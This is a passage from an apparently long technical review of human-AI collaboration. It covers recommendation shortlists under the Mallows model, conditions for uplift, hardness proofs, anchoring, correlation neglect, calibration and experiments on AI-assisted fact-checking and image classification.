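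But that similarity figure is hard to interpret. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the comparison was with answers to unrelated requests, when any two answers to the same request will have a good deal in common. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. A similarity score is also only indirect evidence about uplift, since two similarly worded recommendations could still suit different people.

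Other results show that raising the temperature can increase variety. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more diverse output at higher temperatures, based on 15 samples at each temperature from 0.2 to 2.0. But having the model think in a mixture of languages at 1.0 produced about as much diversity as having it think in English at 2.0. The effect of temperature seems to vary with the model and the task, and other methods can achieve the same variety with less randomness.

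High temperatures also produce bad answers, much as Mallows noise fills places with items nobody wants. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which examined how well language models represent the views of demographic groups, found that invalid responses increased markedly as the temperature rose. The researchers chose 0.9, which improved the match with people's views while somewhat limiting invalid responses. Their broader conclusions about how representative the models were did not depend on the temperature.

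In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) traced the loss of accuracy in mathematics at high temperatures to wrong tokens at sensitive points in the reasoning. They trained a small classifier to predict where a random choice would be risky. The model then picks the likeliest token at those points and samples at a high temperature elsewhere, which gives a better balance of quality and diversity.

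Evidence on varying only the temperature from sample to sample is less encouraging. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) studied tasks in which a model makes K attempts at a question and succeeds if at least one is right. This is like showing a shortlist to a user who always recognizes a right answer. Even the best mixture of temperatures usually did only modestly better than a single temperature chosen to suit K. These questions have correct answers, so the result may not carry over to matters of taste.

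A tool can instead deliberately vary the content of its answers, which is closer to a designed lottery. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased the measured diversity of a model's responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports a more direct test involving people's values, in which candidate answers that differed only through temperature sampling under-represented some values, such as traditional ones. Every method failed when researchers used those candidates to steer models towards a given value.

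Negatively correlated sampling makes each candidate less likely to resemble the others. When candidates were sampled this way, fine-tuning raised the adapted models' win rates from close to chance to around 70–90%. The gains extended to values that ordinary sampling already represented well, so covering the neglected values did not make results worse for the others. But the experiment measured how well models learned from the candidates, not whether people choosing among them did better than they would have alone.

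## When no system can help everyone, and how to find one that does

Song and colleagues write that when users' top preferences differ sharply, uplift is feasible only if the list has room for all their favourites. In the top-item case, this holds for a fixed list. But if the list varies, two places can be enough for three favourites, provided users do badly enough alone.

### The limit set by the baselines

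Suppose that each user values one item and that the n types all have different favourites. Let b_i be type i's success rate without the system, and let d_i be the probability that the algorithm shows type i's favourite. A user can't pick an item the algorithm doesn't show her, so her success rate with the system is at most d_i. Uplift therefore requires d_i > b_i for every type.

A list of k items holds at most k favourites, so the probabilities d_i add up to at most k. Uplift is therefore possible only if

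b_1 + b_2 + … + b_n < k

If several types share a favourite, only the highest of their baselines counts towards the sum. The limit applies to every way of choosing the list, random or not, and doesn't depend on the Mallows formula.

With three types and two places, uplift is impossible if each type alone finds its favourite at least two thirds of the time. The next table gives this limit for other cases in which all types are equally accurate. The last column gives the equivalent Mallows accuracy for a catalogue of 10,000 items.

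| Types with different favourites | Places on the list | Success alone must be below | Accuracy must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 66.7% | 1.10 |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.92 |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 0.36 |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.01 |

A single algorithm can serve a very diverse population only if its users are very bad at finding things for themselves. Accurate users are the hardest to help, as Song and colleagues also concluded from their sushi simulations.

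The limit is nearly exact when users can easily reject each other's favourites. Suppose there are ten items and three types of user, and each type ranks the other two types' favourites last. At an accuracy of 0.916, each type succeeds 60.0% of the time alone. An equal lottery over the three pairs of favourites raises this to 66.5%, just short of the two-thirds limit.

The types need not be equally good at choosing. Suppose there are 100 items and three types, which succeed alone 90%, 60% and 40% of the time. These baselines add up to 1.9, so two places are just enough. The algorithm can show the favourites of the first and second types on 56.7% of visits, those of the first and third on 36.7%, and those of the second and third on 6.7%. Each type then gains about 3.3 percentage points. An equal lottery would cut the first type's success rate from 90% to 67%.

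Staying under the limit doesn't guarantee uplift, because users may still pick the wrong item from a list that includes their favourite. To find out whether an algorithm achieves uplift, a designer has to calculate each type's expected utility.

### Checking a given algorithm

To check the algorithm, the designer works out how often it shows each possible list and how often each type picks each item from that list. The designer then compares each type's expected utility with that type's baseline.

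For a Mallows algorithm, Song and colleagues derive an exact formula for the first step. Number the items by the algorithm's true ranking and let φ be its accuracy. The probability that it shows a particular set S of k items is

P(S) = exp(−φ × (sum of the positions in S − k(k + 1)/2)) × (s_1 × … × s_k) / (s_m × … × s_{m−k+1})

where s_j = 1 + exp(−φ) + … + exp(−(j − 1)φ), as before. The first factor depends only on how far down the algorithm's ranking the items in S are. It equals 1 for the algorithm's true top k and shrinks by exp(−φ) for each extra place. With three items, lists of two and an accuracy of 1, the formula gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the probabilities used earlier to work out how Alice and Bob fare.

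The second step looks harder because the direct way to calculate how often a user picks an item from a list is to add up the probabilities of all the rankings that place it above the rest of the list. Twenty items have more than two quintillion rankings. In *Assortment Optimization Under the Mallows model*, Desir, Goyal and colleagues (2016) found efficient ways to do this calculation for shops deciding which products to stock. Song and colleagues adapt one of them, a dynamic program that builds up the answer one item at a time.

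The program relies on the fact that a Mallows ranking can be built by inserting items one at a time, starting with the user's favourite. The t-th item lands in position j with probability exp(−φ(t − j)) / s_t, where φ is now the user's accuracy. After each insertion, the program stores only the current pick, which is the highest listed item, and its position. An unlisted item that lands above the pick moves it down one position, and a listed item that lands above it becomes the new pick.

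Suppose the list contains items 1 and 3 and the user's accuracy is 1. Item 1 goes into the ranking first. Item 2, which isn't on the list, lands below it with probability 0.731 and above it with probability 0.269. Item 3 replaces item 1 as the pick only if it lands above item 1, which happens with probability 0.090 if item 1 is in first position and 0.335 if item 1 is in second. Item 1 therefore remains the pick with probability 0.731 × 0.910 + 0.269 × 0.665 = 0.844, which matches the figure from listing all six rankings.

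For one list and one type, the program updates at most about m² combinations at each of m insertions, so even a catalogue of several hundred items is manageable. The third step is easy because a user choosing alone picks her j-th best item with probability exp(−(j − 1)φ) / s_m.

The check can be slow when there are many possible lists. A catalogue of 100 items has 4,950 lists of two and 161,700 lists of three, but 17 trillion lists of ten. For a fixed list length k, the number of lists from m items grows no faster than m^k, so Song and colleagues can guarantee a polynomial-time check when k is constant. A noiseless algorithm shows only one list, so checking it is quick for any k.

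For a noisy algorithm with long lists, a designer could simulate the choices instead. A reviewer for NIPS 2016, which published the paper by Desir and colleagues, suggested using simulation to estimate choice probabilities under the Mallows model. Simulation works less well for confirming tiny gains. With 10,000 simulated visits, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point, so a true gain of a tenth of a point would be too small to detect.

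### Why finding an algorithm can be hard

Checking whether one algorithm achieves uplift is easier than finding one that does. Song and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any combination of a true ranking and an accuracy achieves uplift. No known method solves NP-hard problems in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

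The proof starts from vertex cover, an NP-hard problem. Given a map of streets and corners, the task is to decide whether guards at k corners could watch every street, where a guard watches all the streets that meet at her corner. Song and colleagues turn any such map into a curation problem by making each corner an item and each street a type of user, and by adding many filler items that nobody wants. Each user values only the items at her street's two ends, and values them equally. She ranks those two items first, then the filler, then all the other corners.

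If k corners cover every street, an algorithm that always shows the k items for those corners achieves uplift. Every user sees at least one item she values, and she almost never picks the unwanted items on her list because they are so far down her ranking. Without the algorithm, she would sometimes pick a filler item.

If no k corners cover every street, every list leaves at least one type with nothing it values. With 100 types, at least one type must get such a list on at least 1% of visits. If users are accurate enough to succeed alone more than 99% of the time, which takes an accuracy of about 2.3, that type does worse with the system. Uplift is therefore possible exactly when k corners can cover every street, so a fast method for finding uplift would also solve vertex cover.

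This counting argument is simpler than the published one for maps without a cover. Song and colleagues argue that the algorithm would have to be very noisy to avoid failing the same type too often, and that so much noise would fill the list with unwanted items. Their proof treats whether one of a user's two valued items is absent as independent of whether the other is, which can understate how often she sees at least one of them. Counting the visits on which some type gets nothing avoids this step and extends the result to lotteries over sets.

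Song and colleagues also claim that the problem is NP-complete when k is a constant. NP-complete means that the problem is NP-hard and that a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. They give a check for constant k, but their reduction shows hardness only when k can grow with the size of the problem. The number of guards in the vertex cover problem equals k, the number of places on the list, and for a fixed number of guards, vertex cover can be solved in polynomial time by trying every combination. With 50 corners and three guards, there are only 19,600 combinations.

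This matters in practice because Song and colleagues expect k to be small. For a fixed k, a designer can determine whether any noiseless algorithm achieves uplift by checking every possible list. Finding a suitable Mallows algorithm might still be hard, because its true ranking covers all m items and the number of possible rankings grows much faster than the number of short lists. The published proof doesn't establish whether it is hard.

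### Finding the best lottery

A designer who can use any lottery over sets has a much easier problem than one who has to find a Mallows algorithm. Let U_i(S) again be the expected utility of a type-i user who picks from S, and let g be the smallest gain of any type. The best lottery solves

maximise g

subject to Σ P(S) × U_i(S) − b_i ≥ g for every type i,

Σ P(S) = 1, and P(S) ≥ 0 for every set S

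where both sums run over all sets of k items and b_i now stands for the baseline in utility. This is a linear program, because the unknowns P(S) and g are only ever multiplied by fixed numbers and added up. Standard software solves such programs quickly, even with many thousands of sets. Some lottery achieves uplift exactly when the largest possible g is above zero.

A Mallows algorithm is one way of setting the probabilities P(S), so if no lottery achieves uplift, no Mallows algorithm can either. But a lottery may achieve uplift when no Mallows algorithm can. Suppose that three types with different favourites choose at random from five items, so that each succeeds 20% of the time alone. The equal lottery still gives each type 33.3%. A Mallows algorithm must rank at least one of the three favourites third or lower, and it shows that item on at most 40% of its lists of two. A random user picks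 it from half of those, so that type never gets above 20%.

With n types, there is always a best lottery that uses at most n sets. A designer who also cares about average welfare can require every type to gain at least some small amount and then maximise the average, which is still a linear program.

When the program finds no lottery that achieves uplift, it provides a proof that none exists. By the minimax theorem of game theory, such a lottery exists if and only if, for every weighting of the types, some set S has a higher weighted average utility than the weighted average of the baselines. The weights need not match the types' shares of the population.

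If a lottery makes every type better off, it also raises the weighted average for any choice of weights, and at least one of the sets in the lottery must do as well as the lottery's average. The converse follows from the minimax theorem. To prove that uplift is impossible, it is therefore enough to find one set of weights for which no list beats the baseline. For example, the limit on baselines comes from giving equal weights to n types in the top-item case, since no list of k items can give them a total success of more than k.

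Equal weights also show that some populations can't be helped by any shortlist, however error-prone the users are. Suppose every possible ranking of the items occurs in the population, and all users are equally picky and equally accurate. If each ranking has the same weight, the items are interchangeable, so every list of k items has the same average utility. That average equals a single user's expected utility from a random list of k items.

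A random list can't help her. If it includes the item she would have picked alone, she picks it again. Otherwise she picks something lower in her noisy ranking, which on average is worth no more and usually less. When a random list shows three of five items, she gets her first pick 60% of the time, her second 30% and her third 10%. The average user doesn't gain from any list, so no lottery can make every type better off.

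The sushi data are a case of this kind, so rotating the menus, like using a fixed menu of three, could not help every type of diner. A restaurant would have to offer all five kinds, learn something about each diner before choosing her menu, or accept that some diners would be no better off than without the menu.

### Finding the best average

The linear program has one variable for each set, so it becomes unmanageable when lists are long. A solver can instead start with a few sets and add new ones only when they would help. To find a useful one, it must find the set with the highest weighted average utility for a given choice of weights. This is the same as maximising average welfare, with those weights in place of the population shares.

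Song and colleagues prove that maximising average welfare is also NP-hard, even in the top-item case. Some fixed set always achieves the best average without randomness, so the difficulty lies entirely in choosing the set. Their proof uses the independent set problem, which is to decide whether a network contains k points with no direct links between them. Each point becomes both an item and a type of user whose favourite is that item. Each user ranks her favourite first, then the items linked to it, then filler items, and finally the unlinked items.

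The items in this construction are points in a network, and users confuse linked items almost half the time but easily reject unlinked ones. If the list consists of k unlinked items, the k types of user who want them almost always succeed. If it contains two linked items, the types who want those two each succeed only about half the time, so the total falls by about one success. A designer who could always find the best list could therefore tell whether the network contains k unlinked items.

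As with vertex cover, the problem is hard only when lists can be long. If k is fixed, the designer can find the list with the best average by trying them all. Requiring uplift can remove the need to search. In the top-item case, if k equals the number of distinct favourites, the best fixed list that gives uplift is the list of those favourites.

For longer lists, Song and colleagues use a mixed-integer program. A yes-or-no variable for each item records whether it is on the list, and continuous variables represent the probabilities that users pick each item. The rules of the dynamic program become linear constraints on these variables, with a separate copy for each type of user. The original version by Desir and colleagues required guessing one item on the list and solving a new program for each guess. Song and colleagues remove the guess, which cuts the running time by a factor of about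 m.

They tested the program in two settings, with lists of two, four, six and eight items:

| Test | Items | Types | Slowest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar types | 10 to 70 | 2 | 40.46 seconds |
| Many types | 20 | 1 to 720 | 169.92 seconds |

The first test shows the program's advantage over trying every list, because 70 items can form about 9.4 billion lists of eight. The second test has at most 125,970 lists, which a computer could check one by one. Neither test combined a large catalogue with many types, and the two types in the first test differed only in the order of two items. The results support Song and colleagues' view that the program works well in practice for catalogues of this size, but they are weak evidence about how it would perform for a film service with thousands of titles. The NIPS reviewers raised the same objection to the original program, which its creators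 had tested on at most 20 products.

Designers with larger catalogues may have to settle for an approximate answer. Rieger and Segev note that earlier approximation methods for shops work only in very specific circumstances, and they develop more general ones in *Quasi-polynomial time approximation schemes for assortment optimization under Mallows-based rankings*. An approximation is less useful for uplift than for revenue, because a list whose average is within 1% of the best may still leave one type below its baseline. The designer would have to check each type separately. With the exact program, a designer can instead add a constraint that each type's expected utility must exceed its baseline by a small margin.

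### A no-free-lunch theorem

All these methods assume that the designer knows how users choose and how their errors relate to the algorithm's. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, asked what a system can guarantee when the designer doesn't know how the errors are related. In their model, two or more agents, such as a doctor and an algorithm, each estimate the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. A fixed rule then turns those estimates into a single answer.

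Every agent is calibrated, meaning that when it gives a probability of 90%, the answer is yes in 90% of those cases. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent in every possible setting. They prove that every reliable rule must follow the same agent in all but two cases. It can depart from that agent when another agent is completely certain, or when the chosen agent gives a probability of exactly 50%, where the answer makes no difference to accuracy.

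A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a doctor and an algorithm assess 15 patients for a disease:

| Patients | Doctor's estimate | Algorithm's estimate | Patients who have the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 2 |

Both are calibrated. Each estimates a 90% chance of disease for ten patients, nine of whom are ill, and a 40% chance for five patients, two of whom are ill. If each diagnoses the disease whenever the estimate is above 50%, each is right about 12 of the 15 patients, or 80%. A rule that follows whoever is more confident is wrong about both patients on whom they disagree, so it is right about only 11, or 73%. Averaging the two estimates gives the same result.

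Calibration doesn't prevent this, because it describes each agent's estimates taken alone. When the doctor estimates 90% and the algorithm disagrees, the true rate of disease is zero. Peng and colleagues prove the theorem by constructing such a setting for any rule that sometimes departs from each agent. For each agent, they build a set of cases in which the rule does worse than that agent and no better than the others. They then combine these sets into one setting in which the rule does worse than every agent.

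Certainty is the exception because a calibrated agent that gives a probability of 0% or 100% is always right, whatever the others think. A system can therefore safely let one party decide and let the other overrule that decision only when completely certain, rather than, say, 95% sure.

The theorem doesn't rule out uplift. A reliable rule has to work in every possible setting, whereas uplift concerns one population that the designer already knows. Peng and colleagues also compare the rule with its least accurate agent, while uplift compares the system with each user's own baseline. A rule that always follows the algorithm is reliable but harms a doctor who is more accurate than the algorithm. A rule that always follows the doctor is also reliable, but she gains nothing from it, so it doesn't achieve uplift.

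The setting also differs because the questions have correct answers that don't depend on who is asking. Accuracy is also an average over cases, so a reliable rule could still make predictions worse for one group of patients.

Peng and colleagues identify two ways other systems can escape the theorem. One is to learn from past cases how the agents' estimates relate to the outcomes. In the example, a designer with such records would see that patients never have the disease when the doctor and the algorithm disagree. A rule that predicts no disease in those cases is right about 13 of the 15 patients, or 87%, better than either the doctor or the algorithm alone.

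The other is independence between the agents' errors, which Song and colleagues assume in their curation model. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict their guarantee of uplift for a user whose ranking and accuracy match the algorithm's. But Peng and colleagues warn that designers can't generally ensure that a person and an algorithm judge independently, and therefore recommend collecting data on how the two behave together.

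## When users lean on the system's ranking or misread its advice

An algorithm that shares a user's true ranking and is as accurate as she is will be certain to help her only if her errors are independent of the algorithm's. In practice, a user often sees the algorithm's ranking before she forms her own, or relies on some of the same sources. She may also misjudge how useful the algorithm's advice is. Any of these can reduce her gain, and some can leave her worse off than she would be alone.

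### Anchoring on the displayed order

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to whatever starting point a person sees first. Donahue and colleagues model it by changing the distance in the Mallows formula. For a user who anchors, the distance between her true ranking π* and a ranking π becomes

(1 − w) · d(π*, π) + w · d(π_a, π)

where π_a is the noisy ranking the algorithm has drawn and w is the strength of the anchoring. At w = 0, she ranks the items independently. At w = 1, she treats the algorithm's ranking as the truth and adds her own errors to it.

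Donahue and colleagues prove that at w = 1 the user and the algorithm together are less likely to find the best item than the algorithm alone. This holds for any accuracies and for any shortlist of at least two items. (With a list of one, the user has nothing to decide, so the two are equal.)

Like the proof for independent users, this proof swaps the best item with the algorithm's first choice in both rankings. In the earlier example, the algorithm ranks three items 3, 1, 2, and the user, who ranks them 1, 2, 3, corrects its mistake by choosing item 1. After the swap, the algorithm ranks them 1, 3, 2 and the user ranks them 3, 2, 1, so she overrides a correct first choice instead. If she ranks independently, the swap also makes her ranking much less probable.

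That step fails when she anchors, because her ranking's probability then depends on its distance from the algorithm's ranking. The swap changes both rankings in the same way, so they disagree about two pairs both before and after it, and her ranking's probability stays the same. The algorithm's ranking becomes more probable because the swap corrects one of its errors. At an accuracy of 1, this makes the spoiled choice 2.7 times as likely as the rescue, whereas for an independent user the rescue was 7.4 times as likely as the spoiled choice.

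The theorem compares the joint system with the algorithm alone, but uplift compares it with the user alone. If the user and the algorithm are equally accurate, these baselines are the same, so full anchoring rules out uplift. The next table shows how a user's success rate falls as anchoring gets stronger. She and the algorithm share a true ranking, both have an accuracy of 1, and the algorithm shows her two of three items. Without the algorithm, she succeeds 66.5% of the time.

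| Strength of anchoring (w) | Success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% |
| 0.25 | 66.1% |
| 0.5 | 62.4% |
| 0.75 | 58.6% |
| 1 | 55.2% |

Fairly weak anchoring is enough to remove the gain, which disappears once w is above about 0.22.

A more accurate algorithm can make up for anchoring. With three items and a list of two, the formulas imply that a fully anchored user gains if the algorithm's accuracy is more than twice her own. If her accuracy is 1 and the algorithm's is 3, she succeeds 70.7% of the time, which is better than she does alone but far below the 95.0% the algorithm would achieve by itself.

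Donahue and colleagues simulated partial anchoring with five items and equal accuracies. The joint system still did better than either party alone when the anchoring was weak or the list was short. They conclude that designers may want to show anchored users fewer items, perhaps only one. That advice suits tasks with a single right answer, but not users with different favourites, because a list of one can't include every favourite.

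Anchoring affects all users alike when they share the same true ranking, but when their rankings differ, it mainly harms those who disagree with the displayed order. Suppose the algorithm always shows routes 1 and 2, in that order, to Alice, who wants route 1, and Bob, who wants route 2. If neither anchors, each succeeds 73.1% of the time. Alice's success rate stays the same however strongly she anchors, because the displayed order matches her own. Bob's falls to 62.2% at w = 0.25, and he does worse than he would alone once w exceeds about 0.16.

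The list contains everyone's favourite, so it should achieve uplift, but its order can prevent this. One remedy is to vary the order. If the algorithm puts each route first on half of visits, Alice and Bob both average 67.7% at w = 0.25, just above their baseline. Users would do better still if they decided what they wanted before seeing the list, because its order could not then influence their choice.

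### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a user who forms her opinion first may draw on the same evidence as the system. A doctor and an AI that have looked at the same X-ray are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If the doctor treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, an error economists call correlation neglect, she becomes too confident.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how large the error can be when a doctor neglects the correlation between the AI's judgment and her own. A disease affects one patient in a thousand. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. The probability of disease is 6.5% after one flag and 83.1% after two independent flags. But if both flags come from the same feature of the same X-ray, the second adds no information and the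 probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who treated the flags as independent would believe it was 83.1%.

Amin and colleagues split the effect of AI advice into two parts:

gain over deciding alone = value of the AI's added information − cost of the user's distortion

The value of the added information is how much the advice would reduce a user's expected loss if she combined it perfectly with what she already knew. The loss from distortion is the expected loss from the gap between the decision she would then make and the one she actually makes. The equation holds for several standard measures of loss, including squared error. Neither quantity can be negative, so advice harms her exactly when the loss from distortion exceeds the value of the information.

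To find out when this happens, Amin and colleagues model a user who estimates an unknown number, such as a patient's blood pressure next month. She and the AI each average a set of equally reliable cues. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that she already has. Precision, the inverse of variance, measures how much someone knows, and each new cue adds to it. Let τ_0 be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the user's cues and τ_A that of the AI's. A user who treats the AI's cues as entirely new does worse with the AI than alone if

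λ > 1/2 and τ_A < (τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

If the overlap is less than half, most of what the AI tells the user is new to her, and even a weak AI helps. If the overlap is larger, a weak AI does harm, and only a strong enough one helps.

The right-hand side of the condition grows with τ_H, so the harm falls first on users who already know a lot. Suppose the prior knowledge and each cue have a precision of 1. The AI has four cues, and the user has three of the same ones, so λ is 0.75. The next table gives the expected squared error for a novice with four cues and an expert with nine.

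| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| With the AI, combined perfectly | 0.167 | 0.091 |
| With the AI, counting shared cues twice | 0.185 | 0.102 |

The novice gains because the one new cue improves her estimates more than the double counting worsens them. The expert learns less from the cue, so the same AI makes her estimates slightly worse. The system therefore fails to achieve uplift in a population that includes both. If novices and experts were equally common, averaging their errors would still show an improvement.

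A better AI would help the expert. Amin and colleagues argue that if an AI improves by collecting more cues from the same pool, its overlap with a given user stays roughly constant. An AI with eight cues, six of them shared with the expert, would reduce the expert's error to 0.093. Amin and colleagues also recommend training systems to predict what users are likely to miss and designing interfaces that separate new information from what the user already has.

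Shared evidence is less dangerous in the curation model than here. There, a user who makes the same mistakes as the algorithm does exactly as well as she would alone. She does worse when she also treats an item's place on the list as further evidence in its favour. For example, a diner who has read the same glowing review as the recommender might count that review twice.

### Weak responses and reduced effort

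Users can also give the system's advice too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) measured this in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements taken from Wikipedia were true or false, and could look things up. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and had a chance of winning another $20 if their probability estimates were accurate. The AI, GPT-4o without internet access, gave the probability that each statement was true. Agarwal and colleagues had calibrated these probabilities, told participants so, and tested whether they understood what that meant.

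In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's help. Agarwal and colleagues used the results to predict how well people would do under other arrangements. They then tested five arrangements on 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under each one. The January 2026 version of the paper reports these accuracies for the second stage, along with the AI's accuracy by itself:

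| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's assessments | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's assessments | 72.3% |
| People with a simplified three-level assessment | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its assessments | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its assessments | 74.9% |

People who saw the AI's assessments did about 3.5 points better than people who didn't, but slightly worse than if they had copied the AI. Their advantage came from statements the AI was unsure about. When it gave a probability of 50%, first-stage participants were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy it.

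Participants seem to have erred mainly by trusting themselves too much, rather than by trusting the AI too little. Of the statements that first-stage participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's response to the AI would add only 0.1. These estimates assume that everyone combines their own evidence with the AI's in the same way. An earlier study found the opposite in radiologists, who judged their own evidence well but gave the AI's too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better but be more suspicious of outside advice.

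Giving good advice too little weight reduces a user's gain but shouldn't by itself make her worse off. If she overestimates the strength of her own evidence, and that evidence is independent of the AI's, she changes her mind only when the AI's evidence is stronger than she thinks hers is. The AI's evidence is then also stronger than hers really is, so the changes she makes are more often right than wrong, though she makes too few of them.

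Reduced effort threatens uplift more, because it lowers the quality of the user's own judgement. In the second stage, people used outside sources for 63.0% of statements when they saw the AI's assessments and 69.4% when they didn't, a fall of about 9%. They clicked on a search link for 37.2% of statements rather than 41.8% (a fall of about 11%), and spent 44.6 seconds on each statement rather than 48.3 (about 8%). Effort fell most when the AI was confident.

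In this experiment, the drop in effort did little harm. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that it lowered the accuracy of people's own judgements by 0.1 points overall, and by 2.7 points for statements the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true. The AI's information more than made up for this. They cite an experiment with recruiters in which the effect was much larger. More precise AI predictions reduced the recruiters' effort by nearly 40%, and they made better decisions with a less precise AI.

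Putting in less effort is most likely to harm users who would have done well on their own. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time and people copy its answers without checking. Someone who would have been right 65% of the time gains 10 percentage points, while someone who would have been right 85% of the time loses 10. Accuracy doesn't measure the time people save, though, and a user might reasonably accept a few more mistakes in return for less work.

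The experiment doesn't show whether anyone did worse with the AI than alone. Agarwal and colleagues divided participants by comprehension, effort, performance and overconfidence, but compared these groups across forms of AI help, not with people who had none. The 3.5 points are an average, so they are evidence of augmentation rather than uplift.

The gain also depended on the statement. With the three-level assessment, people were right about 73% of the time on statements the AI rated as probably false, compared with 61% without help. On statements it rated as probably true, they were right 78% of the time, compared with 74% without help. The AI's assessments made little difference on the uncertain statements, so showing them added almost nothing once the AI was deciding the cases it was confident about.

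### Confidence scores that users can't use

The fact-checkers made poor use of calibrated probabilities. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that calibration may not be enough even for a rational user. Suppose a doctor must make a yes-or-no decision about whether to treat a patient. She has her own level of confidence that the patient is ill, and the AI provides another. She is rational, in the paper's sense, if more confidence never makes her less willing to treat. For example, if she would treat a patient when both she and the AI are 70% confident, she would also treat that patient if both were 80% confident.

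There are provably infinitely many situations in which the AI is perfectly calibrated and the doctor's own confidence is a sensible guide, but no rational way of combining the two is the best way. This is because calibration is an average over all patients, so the AI's confidence can mean something different for patients the doctor is doubtful about.

For example, suppose a doctor and an AI assess 80 patients. Each entry in the table is the number who are ill out of the number in that group.

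| Doctor's own confidence | AI's confidence is 60% | AI's confidence is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| High | 11 of 20 | 38 of 40 |

The AI is calibrated, since 18 of the 30 patients in the first column are ill and 40 of the 50 in the second. The doctor's confidence is also informative, as 45% of her low-confidence patients are ill, compared with 82% of the others. But among her low-confidence patients, those with higher AI scores are ill less often. This could happen if the AI's highest scores often come from a harmless condition that looks like the disease on a scan but that the doctor can recognise at the bedside.

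Alone, the doctor treats her high-confidence patients and is right about 60 of the 80, or 75%. With the AI, she would do best by also treating the doubtful patients it rates at 60%, which would raise this to 64, or 80%. But she would then be treating patients rated at 60% while leaving equally doubtful patients rated at 80% untreated. No rational policy, in the sense defined above, gets more than 60 right, so the AI can't give her uplift even though it is informative and perfectly calibrated.

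The theorem is about missed gains rather than harm. A doctor can always ignore the AI, so as long as her own confidence is a sensible guide, her best rational policy is never worse than her baseline. She may still choose a worse policy. If she follows the AI and treats all 80 patients, she is right about only 58.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose that the AI's confidence should be aligned with the user's, meaning that when either party's confidence rises and the other's doesn't fall, the true probability doesn't fall either. The AI can still disagree with the doctor's judgement, and "aligned" here doesn't refer to whether it shares her values or, as in the curation model, her true ranking.

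If the alignment is perfect, some rational policy is also the best policy. If violations of alignment are limited by a number α, the best rational policy comes close. When a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, it falls short by at most 2.5α. With α = 0.02, a doctor who follows it loses at most 5 percentage points of accuracy compared with the best possible use of the AI.

One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the AI would report 70% and 20% for the two groups of doubtful patients, and 55% and 95% for the others. The doctor could then treat everyone above 50% and be right about 64 of the 80. The AI would need her confidence level before giving its figure, so she would have to record her opinion first, which would also make it harder for her to anchor on the AI's.

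Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez compared four tasks in which people made decisions with an AI's help. The results suggest that people decide better when the AI's confidence is more closely aligned with theirs. But the tasks also differed in other ways, which may partly explain why people decided better in some than in others.

Alignment may also have to be specific to the user. A doctor who can recognise the harmless condition and a colleague who can't need different corrections, even if both say they are doubtful. A system calibrated on the two together could be well aligned on average and still mislead one of them.

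### Agreeing with users to keep their trust

Users who have learned to distrust a system may ignore it when they most need it. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models this problem and proposes a remedy. In the model, a user follows her own judgement whenever she is confident. When she is unsure, she follows the AI with probability r, the share of her confident cases in which the AI agrees with her. An AI that often contradicts her when she is confident therefore has less influence when she is unsure.

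The model implies that

gain over deciding alone = share of cases on which she is unsure × r × (AI's accuracy on those cases − her accuracy on them)

Suppose she is unsure about half of all cases and gets 60% of those right, while the AI gets 80% of them right. If the AI contradicts her on 30% of her confident cases, r is 0.7 and she gains 7 percentage points, instead of the 10 she would gain if it never contradicted her on those cases.

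A designer who trains a single AI has to trade these goals off, because making it agree more with the user's confident judgements can make it less accurate on the cases where she needs help. Amin, Yin and Khanna instead train two models. The aligned model imitates the user's judgements, right or wrong, where she tends to be confident. "Aligned" has a third meaning here, which is agreement with what the user already believes. The complementary model is trained to be accurate where she tends to be unsure. For each case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident, so it doesn't have to measure how confident the user is at that moment.

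They tested this system on images of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and dog breeds, which people often confuse. People alone were right 65.1% of the time.

| AI | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned model only | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary model only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for the best joint result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
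| Both models, switching by confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The combined system raised accuracy by 10 points over people alone and by 6 points over people with the standard AI. Only the aligned model left people worse off than they were alone. People kept trusting it, but its advice was poor on the cases where they relied on it.

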